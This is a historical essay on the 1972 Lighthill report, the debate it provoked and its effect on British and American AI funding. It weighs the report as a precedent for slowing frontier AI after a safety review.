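# The Lighthill Report as a Precedent for Slowing Frontier AI After a Safety Review

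## What Lighthill was asked, what he argued and how his targets replied

The Lighthill report is a critical survey of artificial intelligence (AI) that the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), the public body that then funded most university science in Britain. The SRC published it in 1973, and British funding for part of the field dried up afterwards. In a safety review, experts assess whether an AI system, or the work of building it, is too dangerous to continue unchanged. Could such a review lead to a similar loss of funding for frontier AI, today's most capable general-purpose models?

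"The same" could mean a funding withdrawal, a pause or a slowdown. In a funding withdrawal, a funder stops paying for work, but others may still pay for it, so a laboratory with a second source of money can carry on. A pause halts a defined kind of work for a set time or until the people doing it meet some condition, and it holds only if all of them agree to it or somebody has the authority to order it. A slowdown is a lower pace of development without a full halt, and it may come from money, rules or caution. The British case in the 1970s was a funding withdrawal. Anyone who treats it as a precedent for a pause, or for a slowdown that includes every developer, has to explain how withdrawing funding would produce that result.

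### How the report came about

Much of British AI in the 1960s grew up at Edinburgh University. Donald Michie, who had served at Bletchley Park during the war at the same time as Alan Turing, became director of a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception there in 1966. The theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him a year later. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, the arrangement soured quickly, with Gregory leaving in 1970 and those who stayed falling out over administrative chores and access to computers. An SRC grant had helped set up the department, and by the early 1970s the SRC was worried that British AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised. Meanwhile, Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were both pressing for expensive American computers.

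On 20 September 1971 Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, wrote to Lighthill about a review of the field. In *What is science for?* (2020), which draws on the private papers of both Lighthill and Michie, Jon Agar argues that the SRC gave a preliminary steer to what looked like an independent report. But he attributes the verdict mainly to opinions Lighthill had held for years, and the steer does not mean that Lighthill wrote to order.

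Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, an authority on fluid flow and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He was not an expert in AI. The SRC wanted a non-expert because it already had specialist reports and wanted one that would help other lay people, including its own council members, to read them. Lighthill (1972) described his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, as a "highly personal view" formed in two months of reading, letters and conversation. Agar found the bill, which was for thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40. Lighthill submitted the report to Flowers in March 1972, and the published text is dated July 1972. Early in 1973 the SRC published it with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, a volume it called a paper symposium.

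In the same year that Lighthill, a distinguished outsider, advised the SRC on AI, a panel of computer professionals gave it the opposite advice. In an appendix on long-range research to the SRC's own 1972 review of computing science, the panel recommended special encouragement for the machine-oriented part of AI. This is Michie's summary, from his reply to Lighthill, and Michie had an interest in the matter. But Longuet-Higgins, who thought the panel's reasoning poor, also read the appendix as a case for making machine intelligence a priority.

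### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by the motive for doing it. Category A, advanced automation, covered every attempt to replace people by machines for a definite purpose, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech, translating between languages, assembling products, guiding missiles, proving theorems or working out a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements. Because the purpose was practical, he compared the work with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. One British firm had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system for airliners, and the Air Registration Board had certified it after demanding evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. AI had produced nothing comparable. Handwriting recognition looked out of reach, and Lighthill called the large sums that funders had put into machine recognition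 of ordinary speech "wholly wasted". The best work he found in the category was DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data, and he attributed its success to the extremely careful study of detailed chemical knowledge that had gone into it.

Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system. Researchers built models of the cerebellar cortex, visual memory or the way people understand a sentence, for example, and compared the models' behaviour with laboratory data. Lighthill thought that psychology had gained most from this work, because writing a theory as a program soon shows whether it can work at all. He also thought that modellers too often failed to learn the experimental facts, which he, an applied mathematician, called the besetting sin of his field.

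The letter B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill defined a robot as a device that mimics some range of human functions without seeking to replace people in any useful activity. The category included hand-eye machines, programs that played chess and draughts, puzzle solvers, and programs that moved coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Its defenders said it could contribute to both the automation work and the brain work, but Lighthill found that it had contributed little to either. Hand-eye coordination of about the standard that an octopus can learn had proved very hard to engineer. After some twenty-five years, chess programs played only as well as a decent county club member. He also speculated, in a paragraph his critics remembered, that men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children.

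Lighthill used his categories to argue as well as to describe. He reasoned that automation research belongs naturally with control engineering and computer science, and brain modelling with neurobiology and psychology. If those were the only two kinds of work, nobody would think of funding them together or housing them in one department. Whether AI is a single field therefore depends on the bridge work connecting them, which he argued was failing.

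Several of the replies touch on a problem with Lighthill's categories. By his definition, a robot that turns out to be useful is automation (category A), and one that explains something about people is brain research (category C). Lighthill himself wrote that some robots would be absorbed into category C and others into category A. Category B can therefore hardly be credited with any success, because each success is reclassified as A or C. Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, who wrote the longest reply, suspected that this had already happened and that Lighthill was crediting category C with achievements that belonged to B.

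### The combinatorial explosion

Speaking as a mathematician, Lighthill said one general cause of the disappointments was researchers' failure to reckon with the "combinatorial explosion". If a program searches for a solution *r* steps away and has *n* choices at each step, there are *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences to examine. With thirty choices per step, there are 900 sequences of two steps, 810,000 of four and about 656 billion of eight. A machine that examined a million sequences a second would get through the four-step sequences in less than a second, but would need about seven and a half days for the eight-step ones. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer thirty times as fast could search only one step further in the same time.

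That version of the formula is Sutherland's. Lighthill described how the number of ways to group the items in a knowledge base grows as the base gets larger. The effect is similar. A hundred facts make 161,700 different groups of three, and a thousand facts make about 166 million, so a tenfold increase in knowledge brings about a thousandfold increase in groups. He therefore doubted that methods that worked on a table top or a chessboard would work in the real world.

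Researchers usually answered with heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search but may miss the solution. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory gave everyday examples in his reply: to find a letter from the SRC, look in the file marked SRC; to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh, go first to London. A heuristic that discards all but five of the thirty choices at every step reduces the eight-step search from 656 billion sequences to 390,625, which the same machine could check in under half a second. Lighthill accepted that only heuristics had worked, but he objected that people supplied them. He described a chess program as scoring positions by a formula that its programmers distilled from human experience, with the computer adding only speed and reliability. He considered this a serious setback for anyone who hoped for general intelligence in a machine, and he reported a consensus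 among students of the subject that nobody should expect highly general, self-organising systems using a large knowledge base before the end of the century.

Some of the people Lighthill consulted thought otherwise because of SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd had written as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SHRDLU conversed in English about a small world of blocks. It carried out commands to stack them, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done earlier. Lighthill gave Winograd's thesis its own postscript and praised it warmly, including its prose style, but it did not change his opinion of category B. He argued that a large computer and the newest programming languages had been barely enough for a slow conversation on a tiny subject, and that the program could settle ambiguities by formal proof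 only because the subject was so restricted. In a wider world, he thought, the combinatorial explosion would defeat the method. He saw the real gain as one for the psychology of language, which belonged to category C.

Sutherland objected that Winograd's program was not an isolated achievement. It depended on the language PLANNER, mainly the work of Carl Hewitt, and on about ten years of earlier research of the kind Lighthill was disparaging. Sutherland seems to have the stronger case on the history. Neither man could prove in 1972 whether such programs would scale up. Sutherland acknowledged that nobody could know how far good heuristics would go with a very large knowledge base, but he thought Lighthill's confidence that they would not go far was close to an act of faith.

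### What the report asked for

The published text of Lighthill's report does not support Daniel Crevier's statement, in his 1993 history *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, that it called for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain. Lighthill wrote that he was offering no "detailed costed recommendations" and that he assumed the SRC's usual boards and committees would decide on projects, with his personal view as one influence among several. He saw "definite (though not overwhelming) promise" in categories A and C and expected substantial advances in both.

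Lighthill forecast that the field would split over the following twenty-five years. Automation research would join the industries it served, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and the bridge work would lose prestige and then funding. He phrased that last part as a prediction, but he was addressing the body that would decide the funding, and Sutherland read the passages on category B as a condemnation. The closest Lighthill came to an instruction to stop was on a minor topic, teaching machines that would converse with pupils in natural language. He judged the 1970s the wrong decade to begin such research, but exempted basic work on how children learn.

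A careful historian could still read the report as recommending a halt, perhaps by following its argument to the end. If the useful parts of AI belong to other subjects and the remaining part has no good reason to exist, nothing called AI is left to fund. The published version also omits all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, so the version the SRC read in 1972 may have been blunter than the one published in 1973.

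Lighthill did openly ask for a public argument. He said that in countries where military agencies paid for AI (he named ARPA, the American defence research agency), scientists tended to hide their disagreements in the hope of getting more money for science overall. He thought a poorer country had to avoid this, and that the SRC should compare different informed views before it decided. The SRC followed this advice by printing the replies.

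### The replies

Sutherland's main argument was that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" rather than "bridge". He wrote that the category had its own aim, which was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and to state the principles behind them, whether or not any animal uses them and whether or not they save money. He also argued that Lighthill had reversed the direction in which ideas moved between the categories. List processing (a way of handling symbols in a computer's memory) and the practice of storing knowledge as procedures had come out of the basic work and spread from there. He added that robots had a scientific use Lighthill had overlooked. The builders of a machine that takes its input straight from a camera have to deal with shadows, poor lighting and missing edges, which people correct without comment when they prepare data by hand.

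Michie made the same point with an analogy well suited to Lighthill, who had run an aircraft laboratory. He said that calling robot building the bridge between automation and brain science was like calling building wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight. Aerodynamics is the true bridge between those two fields, and wind tunnels are test equipment. Michie conceded that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was at a primitive stage, but said researchers in the field were trying to create it.

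John McCarthy of Stanford wrote the most philosophical reply. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974, he complained that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem-solving as such. He argued that the methods a problem demands depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If he was right, there is something to study that is neither engineering nor biology, and Lighthill had left it out without arguing against it. McCarthy also pointed out a factual error. Lighthill, like early programmers, had assumed that the formula for scoring positions was the heart of a chess program. Those programmers had learned from experiment that programs usually lose because they fail to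 examine the right line of play, and that the rules for choosing which lines to examine matter more. McCarthy and Sutherland both replied that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and McCarthy added that a heuristic, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is a device for reducing it.

Needham sided with Lighthill. He went through the inventions that Sutherland credited to AI and found earlier or independent origins for most of them. He said that backtracking (returning to an earlier choice when a line of attack fails) was a very old programming technique, and that he had come across the need to mix grammar with meaning sixteen years before, in work on machine translation, when the idea was already not new. He accepted that there might be general principles of heuristic search, and named one theorem, but doubted there was much more to find. He considered "artificial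 intelligence" a pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities, but thought it would be equally disastrous for a funder to refuse everything under that label or to favour everything under it.

Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill only in part, though Bushell puts him firmly in Lighthill's camp. He praised the survey, endorsed its scepticism about robotics and declined to defend the Edinburgh department where he had worked beside Michie. But he thought Lighthill was too interested in the brain's hardware and not enough in its software. He held that AI was valuable chiefly for what it could reveal about human thought, and in his reply he coined the name "cognitive science" for that study. Towards the end he expressed sympathy for Sutherland's idea of a basic AI, since understanding a landscape, finding a theorem and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to him to draw on one general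 skill.

Michie also complained about procedure. Lighthill listed some fifty people whose writings or comments had helped him, including McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of MIT and other leading Americans. According to Michie, Lighthill had read these Americans but had not asked for their opinions, although the United States was supporting AI on at least twenty times the British scale. Michie also objected that Lighthill had not asked to see the experimental robot when he visited Edinburgh. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map of the field, directly or at second hand, from Michie himself, because it so closely resembles one in a report on British computing that Michie wrote for the SRC, published in 1965. Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them.

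The defenders conceded a good deal. Sutherland judged that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that the country had too few first-class people to make good use of a sudden £1,000,000. He wanted young researchers to train in the United States, an American PDP-10 computer for them to use when they returned, and five to seven years of generous support for the few individuals who deserved it. Michie disputed the seven-year estimate but agreed about the computer. McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but thought the field had partly deserved it. He said that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and reported it without explaining which mechanism was responsible, and that inventors of general schemes had published dates for achievements that never came. He judged that the field had progressed faster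 than most social sciences but more slowly than many physical sciences.

The four published replies gave the SRC one endorsement, one partial endorsement and two detailed rejections of the treatment of category B. One of the rejections came from a psychologist who said he was no expert in AI. A funder that wanted to keep supporting basic AI could have found respectable grounds for it in the same volume. The experts disagreed, so consensus among them cannot explain what the SRC did afterwards.

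### The debate at the Royal Institution

Lighthill then debated his critics on television in *Controversy*, a series that the BBC staged with the Royal Institution in London between 1971 and 1975. According to Cole (2017), a historian of the institution's public work, a speaker defended a provocative thesis in the lecture theatre before a panel of opponents and an audience that could join in. Cole adds that it was novel to see scientists contradict one another face to face. Lighthill's opponents were Michie, McCarthy and Gregory, and the chemist George Porter chaired. AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* (2017), the page that accompanies the recording, gives the date as June 1973.

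The BBC's programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about using computers, even the largest, to give a robot anything like human intelligence. This claim is simpler and broader than the one in his survey, and better suited to television. In the survey, he argued that one category of research failed to link two others, and he declined to speculate beyond the year 2000.

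In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) planned to win by showing that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments can answer them. He also prepared some jokes. One compared the role of chess in AI to that of the fruit fly in genetics and asked whether Lighthill would prefer geneticists to work on elephants. Another suggested that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI than to psychoanalyse the people who build robots. The outline ends with a list of the public's legitimate complaints about how researchers had spent its money, with the lack of theory at the top. McCarthy may not have delivered everything in the outline. He later wrote in a letter that the broadcast was fairly edited and that the tape was representative of what people had said in the room (McCarthy, 1974).

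American colleagues had meanwhile written directly to Flowers on 16 May 1973. The letter came from Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten others from that institute, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California. Agar found it among Michie's papers.

### Why Lighthill judged as he did

Agar attributes the verdict to Lighthill's general view of research more than to anything about computers. He argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems, and that he judged AI by the same standard as everything else. Agar's notes give some of the evidence. Lighthill delayed publishing his 1952 paper, which founded the study of aerodynamically generated sound, for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it for designers of aero engines. He taught that a successful school of applied mathematics needs members in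 close contact with the places where others use the mathematics. In 1966 he had already attacked fusion research in a minority report. He makes the same point on nearly every page of the last section of the AI survey, where he ties the chances of success in any area to how closely researchers work with the people who have the problem.

The reading fits the treatment of categories A and B very well. It fits category C less neatly, because Lighthill approved of brain modelling as knowledge pursued for its own sake and asked only that the modellers pay attention to other people's data. Perhaps the principle is better put as a demand that theory be tied to something outside itself, such as industry or laboratory data, and category B as he defined it was tied to neither. Michie's record also complicates the reading, because he was interested in industry and helped launch a company to sell software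 for POP-2, a programming language that his department had developed. Agar, who takes this from an earlier study by James Fleck, wonders whether Lighthill knew of it, ignored it or set it aside.

On either version of the principle, Lighthill was asking whether the research was worth its cost. His survey contains no safety argument, although letters he had received could have supported one. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by the year 2000. He quoted these letters to show that the field was still making wild predictions, and he did not consider what would follow if the writers were right. He came closest to a safety argument when he remarked, without developing the point, that it would always be very hard to establish that a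 program for industrial and economic planning must produce acceptable plans and decisions.

Longuet-Higgins was the only contributor to the symposium who wrote of harm to society. In his last sentence he imagined advanced automation developing without regard to the science of human thought, and feared that the spin-off was "more than likely to inflict multiple injuries on human society". He did not say what the injuries would be, and neither Michie nor McCarthy addressed the point.

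## The case that the report stopped British AI research

In the familiar account, Lighthill's review ended a line of British research within about two years because the main funder of that research accepted his verdict. Lighthill submitted his report in March 1972, and the Edinburgh robot project lost its support in February 1973. In 1974 the university put Michie in a separate unit outside its new AI department, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Bushell calls the report's effect "seismic" and writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) doubted that the report had done much harm, but he made an exception for Britain's competitive position.

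This account is plausible because the money for AI in Britain came from the SRC Engineering Board's computer science budget, and a researcher who lost the SRC's support had few other places to apply. Williams's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* records that Michie, Longuet-Higgins and Gregory jointly held the large SRC grant that founded their department in 1966. Gregory got money from the Medical Research Council when he left for Bristol in 1970, but he was a psychologist of perception setting up a brain laboratory, and a robot builder could not have counted on the same support.

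### How the SRC acted on the report

The SRC's formal policy in 1972 was to expand the field. That June it published the computing review that recommended more support for machine intelligence. Michie (1990) wrote in *Comments on Martin Lam's article* that the SRC's Council had endorsed this review, and that Flowers had read it in draft before he commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis. Lighthill's report then circulated informally among government departments and agencies. People inside the SRC discussed it during 1972, but nobody referred it to the Council. Michie argued that the SRC therefore never formally gave up its policy of expansion.

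Michie lost more than anyone from what followed, and he was writing seventeen years later. His memory had shifted on at least one point. He now wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the Edinburgh robot but did not want anyone to run or explain it, which contradicts the complaint in Michie's published reply. His account of the paperwork deserves more trust, since most of it rests on dated documents and Flowers's preface to the symposium.

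Agar describes an internal "office view" at the SRC that it would support Lighthill's categories A and C separately and category B not at all. This followed Lighthill's argument that automation and brain research had no need to share a budget. The SRC's Engineering Board had a Computing Science Committee and its Science Board had a Biological Sciences Committee, so engineers could judge a proposal for better assembly machinery and biologists could judge a model of visual memory. Someone who wanted to build a robot to learn general principles of perception would have had to convince the engineers that it was useful or the biologists that it resembled a brain. A funder that works this way can end a field by rejecting individual applications, without ever announcing a decision to end it.

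It is less obvious why committees with specialist members would follow one layman. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) offers an explanation. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, had sat on a Research Requirements Board, a committee that acted as the customer for government research, and had done jury service in the same period. He recalled that both groups consisted of well-meaning people who did not spontaneously come to a view and were grateful when somebody voiced a strong one. He thought Lighthill's opinion had tipped the scientific establishment in the same way, especially the great majority who had never read the report and knew only that it was unfavourable to AI. Lam was arguing by analogy from a different committee, but his account explains, as the report's text cannot, why a survey that praised two of its three categories damaged the reputation of the whole field.

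The people who objected had little effect. Michie names one dissenter on the SRC's own Council, Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company. By Michie's dates, Freddy, the Edinburgh robot, was axed two months before the SRC published the replies to the report. Nilsson and his ten American colleagues wrote to Flowers in May 1973 to try to reverse the policy, which was already taking effect, but they failed.

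These dates also rule out some versions of the familiar account. The published report and the television debate both came after Edinburgh lost its robot project, so neither can have caused the loss. The private report could have, because Flowers had received it eleven months earlier.

### The reorganisation at Edinburgh

The university made the 1974 changes. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) gives the fullest account of them. It is partly a memoir, because Jim Howe ran one of the competing groups before 1974 and headed the new department from 1977 to 1996. He recalls that when Gregory resigned in 1970, the university turned the original department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee. Michie's group became the Department of Machine Intelligence, Longuet-Higgins's became the Theoretical Psychology Unit, and Howe took over Gregory's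 Bionics Research Laboratory. Bernard Meltzer, who worked on getting computers to prove theorems, brought in his own group as the Department of Computational Logic. Michie had therefore gone from directing the whole enterprise to heading one of four groups before Flowers approached Lighthill.

The School failed to stop the quarrels. The University Court appointed a committee under Professor Norman Feather, which consulted people inside and outside Edinburgh and reported in 1974. The committee recommended that the university keep AI research but change its organisation. The university scrapped the School, set up a single Department of Artificial Intelligence with Meltzer as its first head, and created a Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie's work.

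Howe attributes this inquiry to tension among senior staff. A defender of the familiar account could fairly answer that the committee sat after Lighthill's report, when Michie had lost his robot project and had less to bargain with. Bushell suggests another link to the report. He thinks that Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend the department in print cannot have helped his relations with Michie and probably hastened his move to Sussex. But Bushell also reports that the university had considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into its own department during the earlier arguments over administration and computers. The partnership was breaking up anyway, and the report may have decided when it ended and who lost the most.

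### Staff, grants and the robot

Williams, Galanos and Yang, in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, describe the years after the report as a lean time and write that the new department had only four academic staff by 1979. Howe writes that the staff grew from four to fifteen in the 1980s. The accounts are hardly independent, because Williams and colleagues relied heavily on Howe's chronology for their own.

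Four is a tiny staff for a place that had been one of the few AI centres in the world, but we can't tell how far the number fell because neither account gives a comparable count for 1973. Williams and colleagues name nine people who worked on Freddy and six researchers in Meltzer's group, so the old School was clearly much bigger, although these people were not necessarily all there at once and some may have held research posts instead of academic ones. The 1979 figure also leaves out Michie's separate unit. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, both important figures in the early work, left the AI department that year but stayed at the university, joining the theory group in Edinburgh's computer science department.

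Such numbers are hard to interpret because the field was so small that a few departures could empty a laboratory. In Sparck Jones and Lam, *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones estimated that around 1990, even after the recovery, her university had about twenty-five graduate students in biology for every one in AI.

The evidence on grants is weaker. There appears to be no complete series of SRC spending on AI before and after 1973, and Howe, Michie, Bushell and Williams and colleagues do not give a figure for any single year. Alan Bundy, who arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, recalls "a drastic reduction in funding" in the abstract of a talk he billed as a personal account, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019). The abstract gives no amounts, and it dates the SRC's invitation to Lighthill to 1973,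 two years late. Bundy's memory is good evidence of how the period felt to someone at the start of a career, but not of how large the reduction was.

Without the figures, nobody can say whether total SRC spending on AI fell or whether the money that category B lost went to automation and brain research, as the office view allowed. Inflation in Britain was high in the mid-1970s, so even a grant that stayed level in pounds bought less each year. To show that Lighthill's report had a large effect on funding, a historian would therefore need to show that AI did worse than the rest of computer science, which also requires the figures.

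Accounts of what happened to Freddy also differ. Michie says the project was axed in February 1973. Williams and colleagues date Freddy II, the later version, from 1973 to 1976, and its builders published a major paper on it in 1975. Both accounts may be right if the support ended before the machine stopped running. Freddy II could assemble wooden toy models from a heap of parts, using a camera to identify and locate the pieces and rearranging the heap when some were hidden. Members of the team later developed RAPT, a language in which a programmer specifies what should happen to the objects instead of how each motor should move. They described it in the journal *Industrial Robot* in 1978. The robot has been on display in the National Museum of Scotland since 2006.

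Michie also cited emigration as evidence of the damage. He wrote of a "mass exodus" in which the most gifted people left first because they were the easiest to place abroad, but he did not say how many left.

### The research that continued

Howe remembers a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics that lasted for a decade. An overview added to the online copy of Lighthill and colleagues uses the same phrase in an almost identical sentence, so the two count as one piece of testimony. But according to the overview, AI research continued, although Britain did not attempt another major programme until 1982.

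Edinburgh's output in those years supports this. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the Prolog language, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In 1977 Warren and two colleagues described their compiler for it, which ran on the DECsystem-10, the American computer that Edinburgh had pressed the SRC to buy. Bundy and four colleagues wrote MECHO, the largest Prolog program of its time, which solved school mechanics problems given in English and used rules about its own reasoning to decide what to try next. Anthony Davey, a student of Longuet-Higgins, wrote a program that played noughts and crosses and then explained in English the strategy behind the moves. Another of Longuet-Higgins's students, Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the best-known researchers on neural networks, finished an Edinburgh thesis on computer vision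 in 1977.

Hinton's thesis could pass as category C and RAPT as category A. The other projects are harder to classify. A program that solves school mechanics problems doesn't automate anyone's job, and one that comments on noughts and crosses is close to the small, artificial problems that Lighthill had disparaged. He might have called the language programs psychology, as he did Winograd's. On an ordinary reading of his categories, though, a good deal of category B research continued despite a policy of not funding it.

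Robotics was more vulnerable to funding cuts because it cost more than other AI research. The Freddy team had to build a vision system and a programming environment as well as the robot, while someone working on theorem proving or language needed mainly a computer and time. The new department also gained support outside the SRC's control by teaching undergraduates, which gave the university its own reason to keep some AI staff. Its predecessors had taught only master's and doctoral students, but it launched an undergraduate course in 1974–75, an introductory one in 1978–79 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. The evidence therefore fits the claim that Britain stopped paying for a large robotics laboratory and did not start another big AI programme for about nine years, but not the stronger claim that the report ended a line of research, even at Edinburgh.

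### What the SRC would have done without Lighthill

People who say the report stopped British AI research may mean that it caused the SRC's decision, that it gave reasons for a decision that was already likely, or that it set the decision's scope.

If the report caused the decision, the SRC would otherwise have kept funding the research. The best evidence for this is that in June 1972 the SRC published a plan to give machine intelligence more money, even though the Edinburgh quarrels were already years old. The Freddy project ended eight months later. Michie believed that the SRC was going to carry out the plan until Lighthill's report displaced it.

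Flowers's decision to commission Lighthill weakens this argument. As chairman, he had read the specialists' favourable advice in draft and still sought another opinion from outside the field, which he probably would not have done if the first had satisfied him. The SRC's preliminary steer to Lighthill, which Agar documents, suggests the same unease. A plan to give a topic more support also does not guarantee that any particular grant will be approved. Lam thought that without Lighthill's opinion to guide them, committees would have kept wavering and decided partly at random. In that case, some robot projects would have won money and others would not. In his rejoinder in Sparck Jones and Lam, he said that whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill could not be tested.

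Howe's memories support the claim that the report gave the SRC reasons for what it was already inclined to do. He recalls that the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had learned of the discord at Edinburgh. By 1972 one of the three holders of the founding grant had left and the other two were at odds. Any funder might have hesitated to renew the grant in those circumstances, or to buy the group an expensive American computer. Official opinion was moving in a similar direction. Lam recalls that in the early 1970s Lord Rothschild persuaded officials that applied research in government laboratories should have a customer, and that this doctrine shaped a generation of them. It did not govern university grants, but it would have made an argument for practical usefulness sound like common sense.

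Quarrels at Edinburgh could justify a smaller grant to that university but not a position on a whole type of research, and the SRC could hardly have published a ruling on which professors were able to work together. Lighthill provided an intellectual argument that applied to every university and named no one. The evidence suggests that Edinburgh would probably have lost some funding without him, but that the SRC would probably not have refused to fund category B in general.

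The evidence therefore best supports the claim that the report set the scope of the decision. The office view used Lighthill's categories and spared the two that he had praised. Lighthill wanted to reduce work on the bridge between them, which Michie wanted to expand. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill described his purpose as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each side could develop in its own way. Michie accepted that Lighthill probably did not intend people to lose their jobs.

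Edinburgh's losses don't show whether the SRC was cutting a category of research or withdrawing from a troublesome department, because Michie was both the country's leading advocate of robot building and a central figure in the department's quarrels. He would have lost heavily in either case. A list of SRC awards by project for the years around 1973 would help to separate the two explanations by showing whether applicants at Sussex and elsewhere, who had no part in the Edinburgh dispute, also lost their funding for category B work.

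## The case that the American cuts had other causes and were smaller than remembered

In the usual story, Lighthill's scepticism spread to the United States, and by 1974 the Defense Department had turned against AI much as the SRC had. Many accounts call the years that followed the first "AI winter", a period of falling funding and interest. According to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, the term first appeared in 1984 as the topic of a debate at the annual meeting of American AI researchers, where Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both worked in AI through the 1970s, warned of another one. If the story is true, a report written for a British funder also slowed research in the United States.

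In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Thomas Haigh argues that the field as a whole had no winter in the 1970s. He accepts that one began in the late 1980s and that a few elite laboratories may have suffered earlier. He points out that those laboratories trained the people who later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their troubles shaped what everyone else remembers. In a later interview, summarised by the podcast network TWiT, he spoke of a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University.

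### Evidence that the field grew

Haigh's best figures are for SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report came out and 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, or under 5 per cent a year, so a general boom in computing can't explain SIGART's growth. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

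He also cites the international AI conference of 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants, and the steady rise of the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 1970 to 1980 in Google's count of words in English-language books. In 1979 American researchers founded their own national association, partly because they wanted more independence than the ACM allowed its special interest groups.

Conference attendance and the word count are weaker evidence than the membership figures. Haigh gives no attendance figure for the early 1970s to compare with the one for 1977. The word count includes books that attacked AI, and he mentions that a series of them appeared. Even the membership figures measure interest more directly than research. SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many small ones and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.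 Anyone in that last group could join without holding a research post or a grant.

Haigh presents his two data sources as a first step. He believes that AI was spreading to many more universities, but he counts neither departments nor dollars. Other histories provide some of the missing evidence. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, lists nine universities in a second tier of ARPA-funded AI research, among them Massachusetts, Rutgers and Texas. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, adds new employers, including Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, which opened in 1971. She also dates the first commercial sponsors that did not depend on military contracts to around 1970. A field can grow while its oldest laboratories lose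 money, so Haigh's evidence refutes the idea of a general collapse but does not show what happened to military funding.

### Pressure from Congress and ARPA before 1973

ARPA had supplied most of the American money for AI since the early 1960s, and had concentrated it on MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Much of it paid for undirected research, which had no stated practical or military use. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum, who led the DENDRAL work at Stanford, recalled that his early proposals briefly stated what he thought was important and roughly how he would do it. He also recalled that nobody at ARPA objected if he decided halfway through a year that a different problem was more interesting.

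ARPA's rules began to tighten in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts became head of its computing office. He set up a formal AI programme, divided it into subprogrammes and gave it a line in the budget, which he had to justify to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress. The National Research Council concluded that researchers felt constrained, and to some extent were, but that the flow of ARPA's AI money to the three main universities "did not cease or even diminish much". Demand for interim reports and tangible results did grow. The finding on funding is often useful to revisionists, but it needs some caution because the council's chapter relies mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI centres, and has no yearly series for AI funding before 1984.

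In November 1969 Congress added the Mansfield Amendment to the law authorising the defence budget. It barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function" (quoted in *William A. Bardeen*, Hill's 2026 biography of the physicist). Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana thought that the department, then fighting the Vietnam War, was out of control and should keep to its main business. Civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation could pay for basic research.

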